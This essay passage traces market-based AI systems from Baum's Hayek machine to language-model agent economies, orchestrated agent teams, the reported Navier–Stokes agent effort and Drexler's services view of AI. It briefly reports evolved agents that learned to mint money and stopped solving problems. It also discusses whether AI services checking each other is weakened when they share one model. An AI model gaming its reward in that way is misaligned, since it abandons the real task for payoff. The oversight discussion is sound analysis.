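Eric Baum, a researcher at NEC in New Jersey, built such an economy and named it the Hayek machine. In the version that Baum and Durdanovic describe, each agent is a short program with some money. One agent at a time owns the whole problem, and only the owner may act on it. The steps are:

1. Each agent works out what it would do next and how much the result would be worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
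2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the current owner and becomes the new owner.
3. The new owner acts, collects any reward, and receives the next winner's bid.

An agent that grows rich enough creates a mutated copy of itself, gives it some starting money and takes a share of its profits. The system charges a tiny tax on computing time and deletes agents that lose their starting money.

Baum and Durdanovic published the bids from one run on Rush Hour, a puzzle in which a player slides toy cars around a crowded grid to let a marked car out. Four agents solved it in five turns, for a reward of 13.

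| Agent | Paid | Received | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | +0.620 |
| A1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | +1.839 |
| A1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | +4.533 |
| A1198 (two turns) | 13.741 | 13.000 | −0.741 |

A1198 also bid 13.853 for its second turn, but it was already the owner, so it paid itself. It slightly overestimated the reward and lost money here, though it made a profit on other puzzles. The first three agents made money without receiving the reward, because each left the puzzle in a position that the next agent valued more highly.

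The gains and losses add up to 6.251, which is the reward of 13 minus the opening bid of 6.749. Agents as a group can therefore gain only by solving puzzles. Suppose an idle agent tried to copy H59 by claiming a place in the chain just before A1006. It would have to outbid A1006 with, say, 9.210. Since the cars hadn't moved, A1006 would then buy the puzzle for 9.208, and the idle agent would lose 0.002 each time until the system deleted it.

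A market of agents needs property rights as well as conservation of money. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system in 1987 that conserved credit, but Kwee and colleagues note that its agents could steal from one another. Baum and Durdanovic tested both conditions by removing each one. When agents could create money, they learned to create it and stopped solving problems. When the highest bidder was only more likely to win, owners could lose the problem to a lower bid, and the system never solved more than very small problems.

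### What the Hayek machine solved

The main test was Blocks World, in which the system had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks between three stacks. It earned a reward only if the finished copy was right. In the best run, it solved almost 90% of problems with 200 blocks, using hundreds of agents in sequence. The agents had divided into three types that nobody had designed. "Cleaners" removed wrong blocks, "stackers" added right ones, and "closers" declared the copy finished. The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried solved problems with at most eight blocks.

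However, the 200-block result depended on a built-in function that counted how many blocks were already correct. Without it, the system managed about 50 blocks, still several times more than rival systems. It also learned to solve about half of a Rubik's cube and, over several runs, 15 of the 40 Rush Hour puzzles. Progress stopped when the next improvement required a long piece of code that random mutation was unlikely to produce, because the payments could only reward useful agents that already existed.

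Others had trouble repeating the success. When Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version in 2001, it usually stalled at about five blocks. Five hand-installed agents known to solve the problem reached 30 blocks within 1,000 attempts. But once the system could create new agents, progress slowed sharply, probably because newcomers always outbid the existing agents and disrupted their work.

In the Hayek machine, winners pay their own bids, so an agent can gain by bidding less than a position is worth to it. In 2020 Michael Chang and colleagues addressed this weakness by using second-price auctions and giving each agent a duplicate to compete with. They proved that the best solution for the whole group was then also an equilibrium for self-interested agents. Their experiments were still small.

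### Language models in the Hayek machine

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious revival. Each agent is a language model with two prompts, one to decide when to bid and one to decide what to do. Its bid never changes. Successful agents produce variations on their prompts, and corrected versions replace bankrupt ones. This deals with the Hayek machine's main limitation, because a language model can write a sensible new prompt where random mutation would mostly produce nonsense.

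In a test on financial research, each agent in the economy could use only one of four tools. The trained economy answered 52.5% of questions correctly on average, compared with 45% for a single agent with all four tools. Qi and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% |
| Without variations on successful agents | 33.5% |
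| Without replacements for failed agents | 26.0% |

The auctions helped, but much less than the creation of new agents did. Results varied by task. In mathematics, the economy's best run scored 57.0%, above the single agent's 51.9%, but its average run scored 43.9%. The economy did better at designing computer chips, where its average score for energy use and delay was 39.3, against a single agent's 43.1 (lower is better).

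These results support part of the 1988 prediction, since useful specialists emerged that nobody had written. But within each experiment every agent used the same language model, whose abilities came from training that involved no trade between agents, so the economy improved how agents used that intelligence but didn't create it.

### Where the intelligence came from

A few companies, each training very large general models, produced most of the progress that Miller and Drexler hoped markets would bring. The companies got past the knowledge bottleneck by training on enormous amounts of text, mostly without paying the people who wrote it. Some writers have since been paid, but not per use. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. A judge in the case had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books did not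 require a licence.

Training also solves Holland's problem without money. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. After each prediction, a method called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the error, then the training program adjusts them all. Training doesn't have to wait for credit to pass back through many rounds of bids.

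Some of these models still have something like a price. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, have 256 specialised parts each and use eight of them, plus one shared part, for each token. If a part gets too much work during training, the training program lowers a number that affects how often the model selects it, and raises the number if the part gets too little. Walras's auctioneer similarly changes prices until supply meets demand, but in DeepSeek-V3 the parts own nothing and a central program sets the numbers.

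Miller and Drexler's prediction concerned a direct market among programs, which *Comparative Ecology* distinguishes from the ordinary human market. A defender could answer that the companies themselves compete in a market, but the market where they buy chips and hire researchers is the human one.

### Orchestrators and bidders

Teams of language-model agents mostly work under an orchestrator, a program that assigns work by instruction rather than by price. In June 2025 Anthropic described a typical example, its Research feature, in which a lead agent plans an investigation, starts several others to search in parallel, and combines their findings. On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many, so some of the improvement may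 have come from the extra computation.

Yubin Kim and colleagues controlled for this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) by giving comparable token budgets to different kinds of team, none of which used prices. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, teams with an orchestrator did 80.9% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. In web browsing, agents that discussed the work as equals did slightly better than those with an orchestrator.

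Bidding can save money when the available models differ in cost. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), Lisa Alazraki and colleagues had models of different sizes submit short plans for each task, then scored each plan by weighing its likely value against its cost. On search and coding tasks, this cost 35% less in total than always using the largest model, and accuracy improved slightly. But the models had no money and kept no profits, so the system was closer to the Contract Net of 1980 than to an agoric system.

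Qi and colleagues criticise orchestrators as bottlenecks because all information has to pass through one program. But they compared their economy mainly with single agents, agents that debate one another, and other evolutionary methods. A fair test would give an orchestrator and an auction the same models, tools and budget, and count the tokens spent on bidding and on training the economy. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence for using prices to organise a single owner's agents is weak.

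### How OpenAI organised 10,000 agents

The largest known team of agents proved in September 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the team's work as a mixture of central direction and open discussion.

OpenAI's staff divided the agents into groups whose members could send each other messages. They asked some groups to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations always behave well and others to prove that they can break down. Meanwhile, a team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations, in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, so they moved agents to it from other problems and showed them the Euler result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding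 agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way. It had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise says that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. OpenAI's account mentions no prices or bids. OpenAI hasn't said how the 10,000 agents divided the work, so they could have had leaders, chosen their own tasks or used some form of bidding.

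The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the roughly 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would have cost about $6.5 million, but the internal model's real cost is unknown.

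This case weakens Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge, at least inside one organisation. Each group knew things the others didn't, and OpenAI used a language model to read and summarise their work. A price could have signalled that one approach was promising, but it couldn't have conveyed the mathematical idea. When programs can read and summarise cheaply, a central planner can collect much more of what its agents know.

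### When should agents trade?

In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could greatly reduce the costs Coase identified in trade between different owners, including the cost of checking that the other side has kept its promises. Some trades that are now too much trouble would become worthwhile, and more complicated markets would become practical. They also expect new costs. If an agent can send a thousand enquiries for almost nothing, sellers may be flooded with them.

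Coase pointed out in 1937 that most inventions change both the cost of using markets and the cost of managing a firm, so whether firms grow or shrink depends on which cost falls more. The telephone helped firms grow because it let managers direct people far away. Language models also lower both costs, and OpenAI's 10,000 agents suggest how far the cost of management may have fallen.

Bidding still uses computing power. Suppose ten agents each read a 5,000-token task description before bidding, for a total of 50,000 tokens. If choosing the best bidder saves 10% of the tokens needed for the work, the auction reduces total token use only on tasks that need more than 500,000. An orchestrator that already knows what each agent does well can skip this step. Bidding makes more sense when the agents know something about their own abilities, or how much computing they'd need, that the orchestrator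 can't easily find out.

Ownership matters as much as size. A company's orchestrator can tell the company's own agents to search for flights, but it has to buy a seat from an airline's agent because it can't order that agent to provide one. Trade is also useful when a company needs a specialist only occasionally or wants several suppliers to compete.

Miller and Drexler described islands of central direction in a sea of trade, which fits this arrangement fairly well. Companies buy access to models at posted prices, then direct their agents by instruction. But the centrally directed areas are much larger than the phrase suggests, and trade between agents is still small. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on one group of problems within a week, while the x402 payments on Base that researchers could trace to listed services came to less than $200,000 over about nine months.

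### Many services or one general system?

Drexler later developed a view of advanced AI that didn't depend on programs paying one another. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI would probably develop as a growing range of services, each with a limited task, rather than as a single agent with its own goals. Some services would develop new ones, and together they could learn to do almost anything, just as a company can enter a new business even though no employee can do every job. A translation service might need broad knowledge of the world, but its task would end once it translated the text. Drexler thought this would also be safer, partly because people could use some services to check others.

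The opposing view is that one general system will absorb the parts. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems free to choose their own actions, including what to study and what to compute, would outperform tools that wait for instructions, so competition would favour them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods that use more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise.

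General models have since replaced many specialised ones. In 2023 Bloomberg introduced a language model trained partly on its own financial archive. Later that year, researchers found that GPT-4, which was not specialised for finance, did better on several standard financial tests. This counts against a market in which separate experts each contribute a small program, as we would expect from Sutton's argument.

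The way people use these models fits Drexler's account better. One model can serve as thousands of agents, each with its own instructions, tools and limited task. To test whether a generalist would take over their economy, Qi and colleagues added an agent with access to all the tools. It multiplied briefly, then fell back to a single copy while the specialists spread. The generalist used the same model as the specialists, though, so the experiment shows the value of focused instructions, but not that separately trained specialists would win.

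Drexler's safety argument is harder to defend if most services are copies of a few models, because a checker may then make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. The argument also depends on tasks staying limited. The Navier–Stokes agents had a definite problem and stopped when they solved it. People decided which problems deserved more agents. An agent told to run a business for a year would have to make such decisions itself, and calling it a service would do little to limit what it did.
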